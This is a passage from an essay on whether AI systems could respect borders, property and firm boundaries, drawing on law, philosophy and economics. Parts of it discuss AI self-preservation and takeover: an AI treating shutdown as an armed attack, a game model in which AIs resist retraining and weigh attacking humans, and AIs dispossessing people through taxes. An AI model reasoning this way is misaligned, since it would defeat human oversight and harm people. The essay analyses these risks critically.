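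Dan Altman, another political scientist, found a smaller decline in conquest in a 2020 study that counted small seizures more thoroughly. States had nearly stopped trying to conquer whole countries, but they still tried fairly often to take parts of them. They now tended to seize small areas, often without inhabitants or a garrison, and hope the victim would not go to war over them.

Hathaway and Shapiro attribute much of the decline in conquest to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy. They note that most of the land seized over the next two decades went back to its former owners. But much of it went back because Germany, Italy and Japan lost the Second World War. Nuclear weapons and American alliances also made conquest more dangerous after 1945, while trade and industry made land less important to national wealth, and nationalism made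 foreign populations harder to rule. These changes overlapped, so comparing the periods before and after 1945 can't isolate the effect of the law. Altman's pattern suggests that fear of war accounts for much of states' restraint, since they still take land where they expect little resistance.

The rule has been under heavy strain since 2022. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions that September. The General Assembly condemned the annexations by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, but the vote did not make Russia withdraw. In 2023 Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh by force, and more than 100,000 ethnic Armenians fled. That case is different because other states already recognized the region as Azerbaijan's. The United States seized Venezuela's president in a raid on Caracas in January 2026, and Israel and the United States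 bombed Iran in both 2025 and 2026. The attacks on Venezuela and Iran involved no annexation, so a count of conquests would omit them, but the rules on force and intervention still cover them.

### From states to an AI

An AI could adopt several parts of this law directly. It could stay out of a state's territory and networks unless it has permission, and avoid coercing governments over their constitutions or foreign policy. It could apply the rule against recognizing conquest, for instance by declining to register property titles that an occupying army issued.

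States' reasons for restraint apply less well to AI. States hold back partly because the victim or its allies may retaliate, and because they want others to respect their own borders. An AI agent working for a government still exposes that government to retaliation, but a superintelligence acting on its own might have no territory to lose and no rival strong enough to punish it. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly note that officials may fear prison or disgrace, while an AI agent that merely follows instructions has no such fears by default. Such an AI's restraint would have to come from its design, and the record of states provides little evidence that the design would keep it restrained.

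Designers have good reason to leave out the law's exception for self-defense, because an AI that claimed self-defense might treat an attempt to shut it down as an armed attack.

The coercion test may also be too weak for a very powerful AI. When the United States stopped buying Nicaraguan sugar, Nicaragua could look for other customers. If one AI system ran most of the world's trade, it could ruin a country by refusing to deal with it, without violating the rule as the court applied it. An AI could also change an election result by talking to millions of voters individually, without coercing any of them. Kolt warns more generally that advanced agents could make vast numbers of individually harmless decisions whose combined effect is destructive.

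Legislators could respond with stricter laws, but AI systems may help write those too. Kolt notes that, at Anthropic's invitation, Claude models contributed draft text to the constitution that guides their behavior. If an AI largely drafted the border treaties it was supposed to follow, its promise to obey them would protect the people on either side much less.

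## The case that a border must be justified

In 1848, after losing a war, Mexico ceded about half of its territory to the United States. A treaty fixed the new border, and an AI that followed the law could easily identify it. Many political philosophers would say that the treaty shows only where the border runs. On their view, a border gives nobody a reason to respect it until someone has shown why that particular state may rule that particular land.

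### Law, resources and entry

A state claims several rights over its territory. The main one is jurisdiction, but states also claim the right to control resources such as oil and timber, and to decide who and what may come in. A government can hold some of these rights without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* gives the example of Canada's provinces, which run schools and hospitals and manage natural resources but have no border controls between them.

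An argument for one of these rights may therefore not support the others. Norway's courts and police protect people in Norway well, which is a good reason for outsiders not to interfere in Norwegian lawmaking. But it doesn't show that Norwegians should keep all the money from their oil. Armstrong (2015) considers two practical arguments for giving states full control of resources: that it protects citizens' basic rights and that it conserves the resources. He finds both compatible with dividing control among several bodies.

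The philosopher Mathias Risse thinks that humanity owns the earth in common, and that a country may turn migrants away only if it already uses its land and resources at least as intensively as the average country. Canada might then have to admit far more people than the Netherlands, even if both are equally well governed. Critics reply that Risse treats land as a stock of useful material, and that a people may have good reasons to leave a forest empty.

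### Why this state may rule this land

Functionalists hold that a state earns its territory by performing the functions of a state there. Their best argument comes from Immanuel Kant. If a farmer fences off a field, everyone else loses the use of it, and the farmer has no authority to impose that on them. Neighbors therefore need a common authority to decide whose field it is, and they have a duty to accept one. Jeremy Waldron adds that this duty binds people who live close together, because they are the ones likely to quarrel. Allen Buchanan holds that the main purpose of political power is justice, which includes human rights, due process and the rule of law. Functionalists can thus explain why residents who never agreed to a state still have to obey it.

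John Simmons thinks that rightful authority depends on consent. He follows John Locke, who argued that people come to own land by working it, and that landowners then formed states and placed their land under the states' authority. Simmons takes past theft more seriously than his rivals do. He holds that settler states wronged Indigenous peoples twice, by ruling them without their consent and by annexing land they owned together, and he denies that their claims fade with time. His theory also gives states a weaker right to control entry than to govern. According to a review of his book *Boundaries of Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, on his theory a state may exclude outsiders only where its members have historical property rights and have taken no more than their fair share.

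Cara Nine applied Locke's argument to groups in a 2012 book. A state that enforces rules about property and contracts adds value to a region, much as a farmer adds value to a field. According to *Global Justice and Territory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nine does not require a group to be a nation to hold territorial rights, or limit such rights to places where states exist.

Nationalists such as David Miller and Tamar Meisels think nationhood matters a great deal. Over generations the members of a nation drain marshes, build towns, bury their dead and put up monuments, until the land means more to them than to anyone else. Miller argues that the nation has to govern the land to preserve what it has made there. Because this tie is older than the state, nationalists can explain why conquest is wrong even if the conqueror governs better.

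Margaret Moore and Anna Stilz base territorial rights on a people who share political institutions, whatever their culture, rather than on a nation. They argue that people have a claim to stay in the place they have built their lives around, provided that they didn't drive someone else out. Stilz gives this right of occupancy to individuals, while Moore gives part of it to groups. For both, the state has territorial rights because the people living in the territory govern themselves through it.

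Stilz (2011), in *Nations, States, and Territory*, argues that a state must meet four conditions to have a right to its territory. It must effectively enforce a system of property law there, its subjects must have a legitimate claim to live there, it must protect basic rights and allow political participation, and it must not be a usurper. Her later book *Territorial Sovereignty* defends a world of self-governing states but not every right they now claim, and proposes changing their powers over immigration, natural resources and political minorities.

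Paulina Ochoa Espejo argues that people who share a place, like a river valley or a city, have duties to one another, such as keeping the water clean, whether or not they share a culture. They work out local rules for living together, and she thinks borders should help them keep those rules. Nine has since moved to a similar view.

### A peaceful annexation

Suppose Switzerland peacefully annexes Liechtenstein, a principality of about 40,000 people with no army. Liechtensteiners keep their homes and jobs, get Swiss passports and the right to vote, and find the Swiss courts at least as fair as their own. Most people would still think Switzerland had done something wrong. *The Irrelevance of History*, a defense of functionalism, calls such cases the annexation challenge.

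Functionalists struggle to explain why Switzerland may not annex Liechtenstein, because both states do their job well. Some functionalists say that any state that protects rights well enough may keep others out, so Switzerland has no right to take over. But once Switzerland has taken over and protects the same rights in Liechtenstein, it meets that threshold there too, and seems to gain the right it lacked the week before. Others would give territory to whichever state would govern it most justly. Switzerland would then be entitled to Liechtenstein from the start if its courts were even slightly better.

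Taylor, in *Territorial Jurisdiction*, offers functionalists a reply. He compares an unjust state to an attacker, who loses protection only against force proportionate to the threat. A state that denies some citizens fair opportunities may lose its right against economic sanctions but keep its right against annexation. If a state fails only because it is poor, other states should send help, which does as much good as annexation with less harm.

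Taylor also argues that justice leaves people some discretion. Someone may spend a free afternoon gardening even if political campaigning would do more for justice, and Liechtensteiners may likewise keep a state that is a little less just than Switzerland.

This explains why Switzerland should not have taken over, but Taylor still has to explain why it should leave. He offers functionalists a right to secede, even from a just state, for any group willing and able to run a just state of its own. This is a big concession, since many functionalists would rather allow secession only from unjust states. But he argues that their critics have to make it too. Stilz imagines the United States keeping its occupation zone in Germany after 1945 and governing it well. Taylor thinks anyone who objects to this is committed to the same right of secession, because the Germans would be living under just rule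 that they didn't want.

He adds that a state's job includes putting right its past wrongs. Until Switzerland returned the country, it would lack full jurisdiction, because other states could rightly put some pressure on it. Taylor accepts, though Simmons would not, that Switzerland's claim might eventually become good, perhaps long after everyone involved had died.

Functionalists also have a simpler answer, that the law should forbid all annexations because they are typically violent and predatory. Taylor thinks this leaves the underlying moral question open. But it may be enough for an AI's designers, who would otherwise have to trust the AI to identify the rare harmless annexation.

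The other theories give more direct grounds for condemning the annexation, though some have problems. Simmons can object that Liechtenstein's landowners never consented to Swiss rule, but few existing states could show such consent, and Liechtenstein might not be able to either. Under Nine's 2012 theory, Liechtenstein's institutions get the credit for making the country what it is, but after fifty years of Swiss courts, Switzerland could claim much of that credit. Nationalists have to show that Liechtensteiners are a different nation from the German-speaking Swiss across the Rhine, whose currency they share.

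Moore and Stilz don't need to show this. Nobody has lost a home, so the right of occupancy is intact, but a people that used to govern itself is now a tiny minority among about nine million Swiss. This is probably the wrong most people have in mind when they object to the case. The answer is less clear under Ochoa Espejo's theory. The Rhine runs between the two countries, and a single government for both banks might manage floods better, though she could reply that the residents of Liechtenstein already have their own rules.

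### Where the line should run

It is easier to explain why Liechtenstein may exist than why its border follows the Rhine rather than the next ridge. Kantians have the most trouble explaining where a border should go. They can tell people to share a state with their neighbors, but almost everyone has neighbors on every side. Miller imagines a group living midway between people founding state A and people founding state B, while some of the group's own members want a state C. All three states might be just, so appealing to justice can't settle which one the group should join. Kant fell back on the fact that people tend to group by language and religion.

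Locke's theory can in principle place a border exactly, because the border follows the edges of people's land. But every owner who refuses to join the state leaves a hole in its territory. The result might look like the town of Baarle, where more than twenty pieces of Belgium lie inside the Netherlands, a legacy of medieval landholdings, and the border cuts through some of the houses. The arrangement works because the two governments cooperate closely. Simmons avoids many holes by treating consent to a state as consent to whatever a peaceful, stable society needs. Owners who have joined therefore can't later take their land out, but those who never joined still leave holes.

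Moore concedes that her principle can identify only the heartlands of groups. Their claims overlap at the edges and sometimes at the center, as in Jerusalem. Miller would compare the claims there and might recommend shared sovereignty. Stilz has a further difficulty because her theory starts from individuals. The United States wrongly expelled the Navajo from their land in the 1860s, but different families' plans might have centered on different valleys, and it isn't obvious that these add up to a single territory.

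Even rivers and cities, which seem to offer firmer lines, don't always settle where a border should go. An international border divides the dense urban area formed by Detroit and Windsor, and people in Windsor may prefer to stay Canadian. Where reasonable claims conflict, Ochoa Espejo would split the difference and Nine would turn to a higher authority. In practice, every theory needs agreement, custom or law to fix the exact line, so an AI has a reason to consult the legal border even if it doubts that legality alone justifies it.

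### Who may vote on a border

A vote among residents may not settle a border, because people can disagree about who should get to vote. In 1973 the British government asked voters in Northern Ireland whether to stay in the United Kingdom, and almost 99% of those who voted said yes. Most Irish nationalists boycotted the poll, and many of them thought the whole island should decide.

Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, uses Northern Ireland to show that people on both sides of a border dispute can be sincere democrats who disagree about which group of people should govern itself. Voting on that question doesn't help, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. For this reason, Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democracy cannot solve this boundary problem.

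Arrhenius thinks democrats already have an answer, which is that everyone relevantly affected by a decision should have some influence over it. He imagines a US referendum on whether to test a nuclear weapon over Nevada or next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. If only Americans vote, they will choose the border site.

Whelan objected that this principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that the principle is an ideal for judging institutions, not a procedure for running them. That is fair, but it means an election official, or an AI, can't use the principle to decide whom to put on the electoral roll.

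In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller (2020) also doubts the ideal. Job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They are entitled to fair consideration, not a vote. A vote may also fail to protect people. Americans outnumber Mexicans by more than two to one, so they could still decide the outcome if both countries voted on the border.

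It is also hard to say who is affected before knowing which options will come up. The philosopher Robert Goodin therefore reads the principle as covering everyone a decision might possibly affect, which gives almost everyone a vote on almost every decision. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading, and that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries.

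A narrower rule gives a vote to everyone who is subject to a government's decisions. Miller prefers it for deciding who may vote within a state, but it can be applied only once the state's borders and powers are settled. To settle those, he would choose political units likely to promote equality and solidarity among their citizens. He expects this to favor existing states in many cases, though it can also support moving a border.

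### Justifying a border to the people outside it

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that democrats must give foreigners a say over border controls. He reasons that a democratic state must justify its use of coercion to everyone it coerces, through a process in which they can take part. Fences, guards and deportations coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so the state owes both a justification.

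Abizadeh thinks Whelan's problem comes from assuming that democracy needs a people whose membership is already fixed. If the people in principle includes everyone, nobody has to settle its membership before the first vote.

He does not want to abolish borders. Ontario and Manitoba have a border, but neither province can close it alone. He considers five reasons for having borders and finds that only the protection of minorities could support a right to close them unilaterally, and only in special circumstances. Protection from tyranny, for example, does not support such a right. Dividing the world into many states protects people from tyranny partly because they can flee, but they can't flee if every other state shuts them out.

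Another reason for borders is that people want to choose whom they share a state with. Abizadeh imagines a world with two states and five groups of equal size. A and B want to live together without the others, and so do D and E. C wants to join D and E. If C joins them, A, B and C get what they want. If D and E are allowed to keep C out, C has to live with A and B, and only D and E get what they want.

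*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* replies that a state owes democratic justification only to people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. Miller similarly thinks that laws that reach abroad give a person a claim to a vote only if they actually shape that person's life. These replies are convincing in the case of a Norwegian who might one day like to live in Japan, but much less so in the case of a refugee who has spent fifteen years in a camp because every nearby country has closed its border.

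Abizadeh's argument applies most strongly to an AI that polices borders, because running the cameras and drones on a frontier is part of the coercion he wants states to justify. An AI that merely stays out of a country's computer networks coerces nobody. An AI policing a border couldn't easily check whether states had justified their coercion, because, as Abizadeh acknowledges, no global institution yet exists in which foreigners could take part.

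### What an AI would look up

Before treating a border as binding, an AI would need different information under each theory:

| View | What the AI would look up |
|---|---|
| Functionalist and Kantian | How well the state protects rights, and whether its failures come from abuse or from poverty |
| Lockean, through landowners | Who first owned the land, how it changed hands, and whether the owners consented to the state |
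| Lockean, through groups | Which group's institutions made the region more valuable |
| Nationalist | Which nation shaped the land and still has ties to it |
| Self-determination and occupancy | Whether the residents displaced anyone, and whether they govern themselves through the state |
| Place-based | Who shares the river or city, and what rules they have worked out |
| Abizadeh | Whether the people kept out had a say in the entry rules |

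Some of the evidence needed to judge a border is easy to find. Human rights organizations publish reports on nearly every country, but for most land there is no record of the first owners. An AI could also read everything available about Jerusalem and still have to decide how to weigh a shrine against a century of residence.

An AI that concluded a state's claim to territory was weak would not gain permission to cross its border. Taylor points out that a state can lose its right against some kind of interference while the interference remains wrong, for instance because it would badly harm bystanders. The AI's conclusion matters more for how much help it gives. If it concluded that the United States had a weak claim to part of California, it should still not break into the land registry there, but it would have a reason to help a dispossessed people prepare a legal claim.

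## Whether property is found in the world or made by law

A land registry lists the owner of each plot, but people disagree about whether it records rights that already exist or creates them. Boundary proponents would prefer that the rights already exist, because an AI could then recognize property without learning any country's law. Supporters of legal alignment can just consult the registry. People who want boundaries justified will ask how the registered owner got the land, or whether the system is fair to those who own nothing.

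### Labor and first ownership

Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) gives the best-known argument that property can exist without government. Locke says God gave the earth to everyone in common, but each person owns their own body and therefore their own labor. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak mixes their labor with the acorns and so owns them. If gatherers had needed everyone's consent first, Locke says, they would have starved. Farmers come to own land in the same way, up to the amount they can till and use.

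Locke sets two limits on this. The taker must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and may not take more than they can use before it spoils. Money greatly weakens the spoilage limit, because a farmer who sells his spare plums for gold wastes nothing and can keep accumulating. Locke thinks people tacitly accepted the resulting inequality when they agreed to value gold. He also thinks enclosing land usually helps everyone else, since ten cultivated acres feed people better than a hundred wild ones.

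Robert Nozick revived this approach in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his theory, people are entitled to whatever they justly took from nature or received from someone who was entitled to it, however unequal the result. But Nozick saw how hard it is to derive a boundary from labor. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice.

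Labor leaves traces that an AI could see without knowing any law, such as furrows and stone walls. But a furrow doesn't show who plowed it or whether they drove somebody else out. An AI would need the plot's history to know that, and the history matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), Nozick accepts that a state need not feel bound by holdings that could have arisen justly but didn't.

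Locke gives an AI a reason not to act on its own reading of that history. Without government, he says, there is no settled law and no impartial judge, and people are biased in their own cases. Once governments exist, their laws regulate property. Under his theory, then, an AI in most of the world today would rely on the land registry to determine who owns land.

### Lines that people expect each other to defend

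David Hume thought that nothing belongs to anyone until people have a convention about ownership. In his account, people fight over goods until they notice that they would all do better if they left each other's possessions alone. Whatever each person holds at that point becomes their property, though Hume doesn't claim that they deserve it.

The economist David Friedman, in *A Positive Account of Rights*, explains how such a convention could hold without police. Suppose your neighbor plans to dump his trash over your fence every week. Cleaning it up would cost you $10 or $20 a week, and getting the city to stop him would cost more. He offers to stop if you pay him $5. Friedman predicts that you will refuse and fight him, even though fighting costs more than $5, because giving in would invite further demands.

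Your neighbor might try to be equally stubborn about his $5, but you wouldn't believe him. Friedman explains this with Schelling points, outcomes that people can settle on without discussion because they stand out. Paying nothing stands out in a way that paying $5 doesn't. He explains Britain's war for the Falkland Islands the same way. Resettling the islanders would have been cheaper, but Britain would have had to replace "defend our territory", a rule that other countries can recognize, with "defend it except in the Falklands", which they can't.

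In an earlier version, *A Positive Account of Rights* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Friedman describes civil order as resting on "a set of imaginary lines". He denies that property depends entirely on the police, because that would leave unexplained why the police protect it.

On this account, an AI should respect whatever line the people on both sides expect each other to defend. It could find the line by watching them, even in a village with no property registry. However, people differ in what they find obvious. Most people asked to pick the same number as each other from a list might choose 100, while two mathematicians might choose 2 because it is the only even prime. An AI that didn't find the same things obvious as the villagers could miss a line they all know, although training on human writing should make this less likely.

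### The owner rule and its opposite

Friedman compares people to territorial birds and fish, which attack a trespasser more fiercely the farther in it comes. The biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues studied this behavior with a game in which two animals meet at a territory worth 4 points. A "hawk" always fights for it, and a "dove" never does. When two hawks meet, the winner gets 4 points and the loser is injured and loses 6, so each averages (4 − 6) ÷ 2 = −1. A hawk that meets a dove gets all 4, and two doves average 2 each.

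Now suppose every animal follows an owner rule, which is to fight when it is the owner and yield when it is the intruder. Each animal is the owner half the time. A newcomer that ignores the rule does worse than the others:

| Strategy among owner-rule followers | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the owner rule | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Hawk | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |

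The owner rule is therefore stable, but so is the reverse rule, under which intruders fight and owners yield. With the roles swapped, the averages are the same: everyone following the rule still gets 2, an invading hawk 1.5 and a dove 1. A single animal that kept to the owner rule in that population would average only 0.5, because as an owner it would fight when it should yield, and as an intruder it would hold back when it could have taken everything.

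The same arithmetic supports a rule that rewards intruders, so stability can't show that a system of property is just. There are good reasons to prefer the owner rule, but they come from outside the game. For example, nobody would plant an orchard under the reverse rule. Hume's convention has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the possessions people agree to leave alone could include slaves.

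The owner rule also depends on fights doing serious harm. If an injury subtracted 2 instead of 6, two hawks would average 1, and a hawk among owner-rule followers would average (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5, which is better than following the rule. An AI that could win every fight unharmed would get 4 every time. The convention would therefore give a very strong AI little reason for restraint, as would the fear of retaliation that restrains states.

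### Ownership after tax

Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that property is a legal convention and that tax law is part of it. On their view, people own what the whole system leaves them with, so nobody has a prior claim to their pretax income.

Suppose an AI agent runs a firm's payroll and sends $1,000 of an employee's $5,000 monthly pay to the tax authorities. Nozick compared taxes on earnings to forced labor, so on his view the agent is helping to take something that belongs to her. On Murphy and Nagel's view, she never had a claim to the $1,000 that the tax could violate. The theory of membranes can't show which view is right, because the same money moves between the same accounts either way.

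An AI that accepted Murphy and Nagel's account would take its boundaries from current law, including the tax code. These boundaries would be fairly easy to look up, but they would change whenever the legislature changed the law. Murphy and Nagel would judge a new tax by whether the system as a whole is just, so the law would still need justification. Although property is a convention on this account, it isn't safe to change at will, because people build their lives around what they expect to keep.

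### A bundle of rights or a right to exclude

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld helped define these parts in 1913. In his terms, a person has a right against someone who owes them a duty, a liberty to do whatever they have no duty to avoid, and a power if they can change people's rights and duties. A homeowner has a liberty to paint the kitchen, a right that strangers stay out, and powers to invite a guest or sell the house. In 1961 Tony Honoré listed eleven standard elements of ownership, including possession, use, management and income.

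Different people can hold different parts of the bundle. In a rented house, the tenant has possession, the landlord collects the rent, and a bank may be able to sell the house if the landlord stops paying the mortgage. An AI that controls the front door shouldn't open it just because the landlord asks, since a tenant can usually keep the landlord out.

The property scholars Merrill and Smith object to treating property as a mere label for whatever bundle of rights someone has. They put the right to exclude at its center. Someone leaving a restaurant needs to know which coat is hers, but not who owns the others or what the owners plan to do with them. If people had rights only to their actual uses of things, a walker could cross an orchard as long as she didn't interfere with growing fruit, but she would first have to find out what might interfere. A "keep off" rule requires much less knowledge,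 though it also forbids harmless crossings.

A capable AI might work out with little effort that a crossing would do no harm, so it needs a simple rule less than the walker does. But the orchard's owner can't easily check the AI's reasoning, whereas she can see whether it stayed out. "Keep off" is therefore a good default. It can't be the whole rule, because ownership has never been absolute. Schmidtz notes in *Property* that easements, nuisance law and zoning all limit what the jurist William Blackstone called the owner's "sole and despotic dominion".

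### Do not cross, or cross and pay

In 1994 a Wisconsin company, Steenberg Homes, had to deliver a mobile home to a neighbor of Harvey and Lois Jacque. The private road was deep in snow, and the easiest route ran across the Jacques' field. The couple refused permission several times and said it was not a question of money. Workers crossed anyway and did no damage, but a jury awarded the Jacques $1 for the trespass plus $100,000 to punish the company. The state's supreme court upheld the award in 1997.

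In a 1972 article, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two ways the law might treat such a field. Under a property rule, nobody may take or use it unless the owner agrees to a price, while a liability rule lets others go ahead if they pay compensation set by a court or other official. An AI dispatcher following a property rule would have sent the truck by the road, however long the road took to clear, while one following a liability rule would have sent it across the field and paid the Jacques a dollar.

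Critch's idea of respect amounts to a property rule, because it makes how one approaches a boundary depend on consent. That suits the Jacques' case, but a strict version would forbid too much. A factory whose dust drifts over a thousand gardens would need a thousand agreements, and the last gardener could demand almost any price. Emergencies are another exception. If the truck had been taking an injured worker to a hospital and the road was impassable, American law would generally have let the driver cross and pay for any damage. An AI can't tell from the fence alone whether it needs the owner's consent or may cross and pay for any damage.

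Liability rules are also riskier for an AI than for a delivery company. If the AI estimates the compensation itself, it is the judge in its own case, which is the problem Locke feared. If it has a great deal of money, even a fair price will rarely deter it from crossing a boundary.

### Property without a fence

Intangible property fits all of this badly. Unlike an apple, which only one person can eat, a poem can have a million readers, and copying it leaves the original where it was. If the prize in the ownership game were intangible, both animals could have it.

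*Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports the concern that AI models train on existing works without directly crediting them. Whether such training crosses a boundary depends heavily on what the law protects. Copyright generally covers a writer's words but not the ideas behind them, and it eventually expires, so copying that infringes now may be lawful once the term ends.

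Patents are even harder to treat as membranes. An engineer who designs a machine on her own can infringe a patent even if she has never heard of the inventor. Nothing has passed between them, so she has not crossed a membrane in the sense of a barrier to influence.

An author can charge readers only if she can stop them from using the work for free. *Notes to Property and Ownership* (Waldron and Penner, 2026) points out that it is therefore circular to justify her right to stop them by saying that a copier takes her profits.

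Even a bank balance is intangible, because it is a promise by the bank to pay. A fraudster who persuades a clerk to transfer the money steals it without breaching a firewall, although Critch's example of Company A getting into Company B's accounts looks like a firewall breach.

### AIs as owners

Hume argued that people leave each other's goods alone partly because they have goods of their own to lose. An AI that can't own anything lacks this reason, so some writers propose letting advanced AI systems own property to give them a stake in protecting everyone's.

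Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers AIs at least as capable as humans whose goals partly conflict with ours. The company that owns such an AI will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI will want to resist. In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

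Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and go to court if the buyer didn't deliver. If it had no property rights, its owner could take whatever it earned. In their model, each side gains only 3 from a trade but more than 5,000 from 1,667 trades, and a war would end the trading.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion than this. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Mutual attack therefore remains stable, and each side has to trust the other. The result also assumes that distant trades count as much as the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only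 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking yields more unless the gains from each trade are larger. In an interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib also accepts that the basic conflict model doesn't fit an AI with nothing to fear from humans. Peace would then depend on how much the AI gained from trading with us.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to rob humans as the other 49 American states have not to seize Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. The states could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make everyone else fear being next, and stop working and investing. This argument could work even if human labor became worthless and humans did nothing but live off their investments.

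In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the interviewer, Filan, objects that a system can drop its useless members and keep the rest. AIs that still do useful work could take everything from humans, who no longer do, without feeling threatened. Assadi replies that today's useful AIs will also become obsolete, and will want to keep what they have saved. He adds that even if the best AIs didn't fear becoming obsolete, the others might refuse to work for them. Filan answers that the best AIs could seize the others' computers and run more copies of themselves.

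Assadi's reply is reasonable if many kinds of AI coexist and newer ones keep replacing older ones. But Friedman's account helps to identify a weakness in it, which is that a rule protecting all AIs and no humans might stand out just as clearly as one protecting everybody, and an aging AI would be safe under either. Assadi considers this possibility and argues that denying AIs rights would make the division between humans and AIs more obvious. That may be true, but the division would remain even if AIs had rights.

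He also concedes that the argument fails if a single AI quickly becomes powerful enough to need nobody else. In the interview he roughly estimates the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

AIs with political power could also dispossess humans without breaking any property rule. They could raise taxes on land until few humans could afford to keep a home where a data center might be built. This would worry investors less than a seizure, because the tax would apply to everyone and the AIs could afford it. On Murphy and Nagel's account, an AI that collected the tax would cross no boundary, and people could object only by arguing that the tax was unjust.

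## Whether a firm has a boundary of its own

Companies own much of the world's property, so an AI that respects property needs to know where one company ends and the next begins. Critch takes this boundary for granted in the example of Company A staying out of Company B's bank accounts. A bank account has a named owner, but other things are harder to assign to one company, such as an engineer who works in one company's building on another company's product. Economists have argued since the 1930s about what is inside a firm, and some think the question is pointless.

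### A factory and its only supplier

Imagine a factory that makes washing machines and buys all its pumps from a smaller company across the road. The factory owns the pump-housing molds kept in the supplier's workshop. The supplier owns the workshop and the presses, and employs the people who run them. Under the contract, the factory's production manager decides each morning which pumps the supplier will make that day.

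Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why anyone organizes work in firms when prices could coordinate it. He answered that using the market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate each deal. An employer instead makes one contract with a worker, who agrees to follow directions within certain limits. The worker moves to another department because a manager says so, not because the pay there has gone up. A firm grows until organizing one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from outside.

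By Coase's test, the factory's firm includes part of the supplier across the road, because the factory's manager directs the supplier's presses every day. It doesn't include all of the supplier, whose own managers still hire the staff and arrange the shifts. Coase accepted that direction is a matter of degree and that nobody can draw a hard and fast line.

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains which tasks a firm is likely to do itself. A factory may have many pump makers to choose from at first, but after it and one supplier have spent years fitting a pump to a machine, neither can easily replace the other. If a new rule on water use then forces a redesign that their contract doesn't mention, each can hold out for better terms while production stops. Williamson expects companies in this position to sign longer contracts with safeguards, or to merge so that a common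 boss can settle the dispute. Courts mostly stay out of disputes between two departments of one company, but until the factory and its supplier merge, they could sue each other over the redesign, so the supplier is still outside the factory's firm.

Williamson argues against the factory buying every supplier, because nobody could rely on its promise to leave each one alone and step in only when that helps. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself. Managers who no longer own the presses may neglect them, and the damage may take years to show.

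Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart had earlier objected that buying a company doesn't make its manager any less self-interested. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines a firm as the assets it owns. No contract covers everything, and an asset's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher wants a second print run that the contract doesn't mention, whoever owns the printing press decides. On this definition, the factory's firm includes the molds across the road but not the presses around them, and the manager's daily orders don't change that.

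*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as only the power to decide who may use an asset. In its example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that a tycoon, the only customer, values at 240. The chef needs a yacht to cook on. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon, and an equal three-way split gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the cost. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the tycoon can hire a different skipper, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon. They get 120 each, and the chef learns the cuisine.

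Ownership here works much like the border between the two states that shared a river, because it determines what each side can fall back on if talks fail. That gives an AI a good reason to respect the line between what each side owns, since people would invest differently if an AI could use the yacht without asking. But unlike a person's skin, this line can be moved by a sale, as it would be if the factory bought the presses.

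Other economists deny that a firm has a real boundary. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction and a nexus of contracts, meaning the common party to separate agreements with workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. They thought it made "little or no sense" to distinguish what is inside a firm from what is outside, as Gindis (2009) recounts in *From Fictions and Aggregates to Real Entities*. *Authority and Hierarchy* describes a similar argument by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who saw no real difference between a manager firing an employee and a shopper "firing" a grocer. On this view, a factory has different kinds of contract with its supplier and its night shift, but the night shift is no more inside the firm than the supplier is.

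Hart and Moore have a convincing answer to the grocer comparison. The factory's managers can dismiss one of their own workers and keep everyone else, but if they dislike one of the supplier's press operators, they can only stop dealing with the supplier and lose its whole staff and its presses.

An AI agent told to "stay inside the firm" would therefore need to know which theory of the firm its user had in mind. For most tasks, it would do better to read the contract than to decide what a firm is. An agent working for the factory can learn from the contract that it may set the supplier's schedule and inspect the molds but may not open the supplier's payroll files.

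### Which creditors can reach which assets

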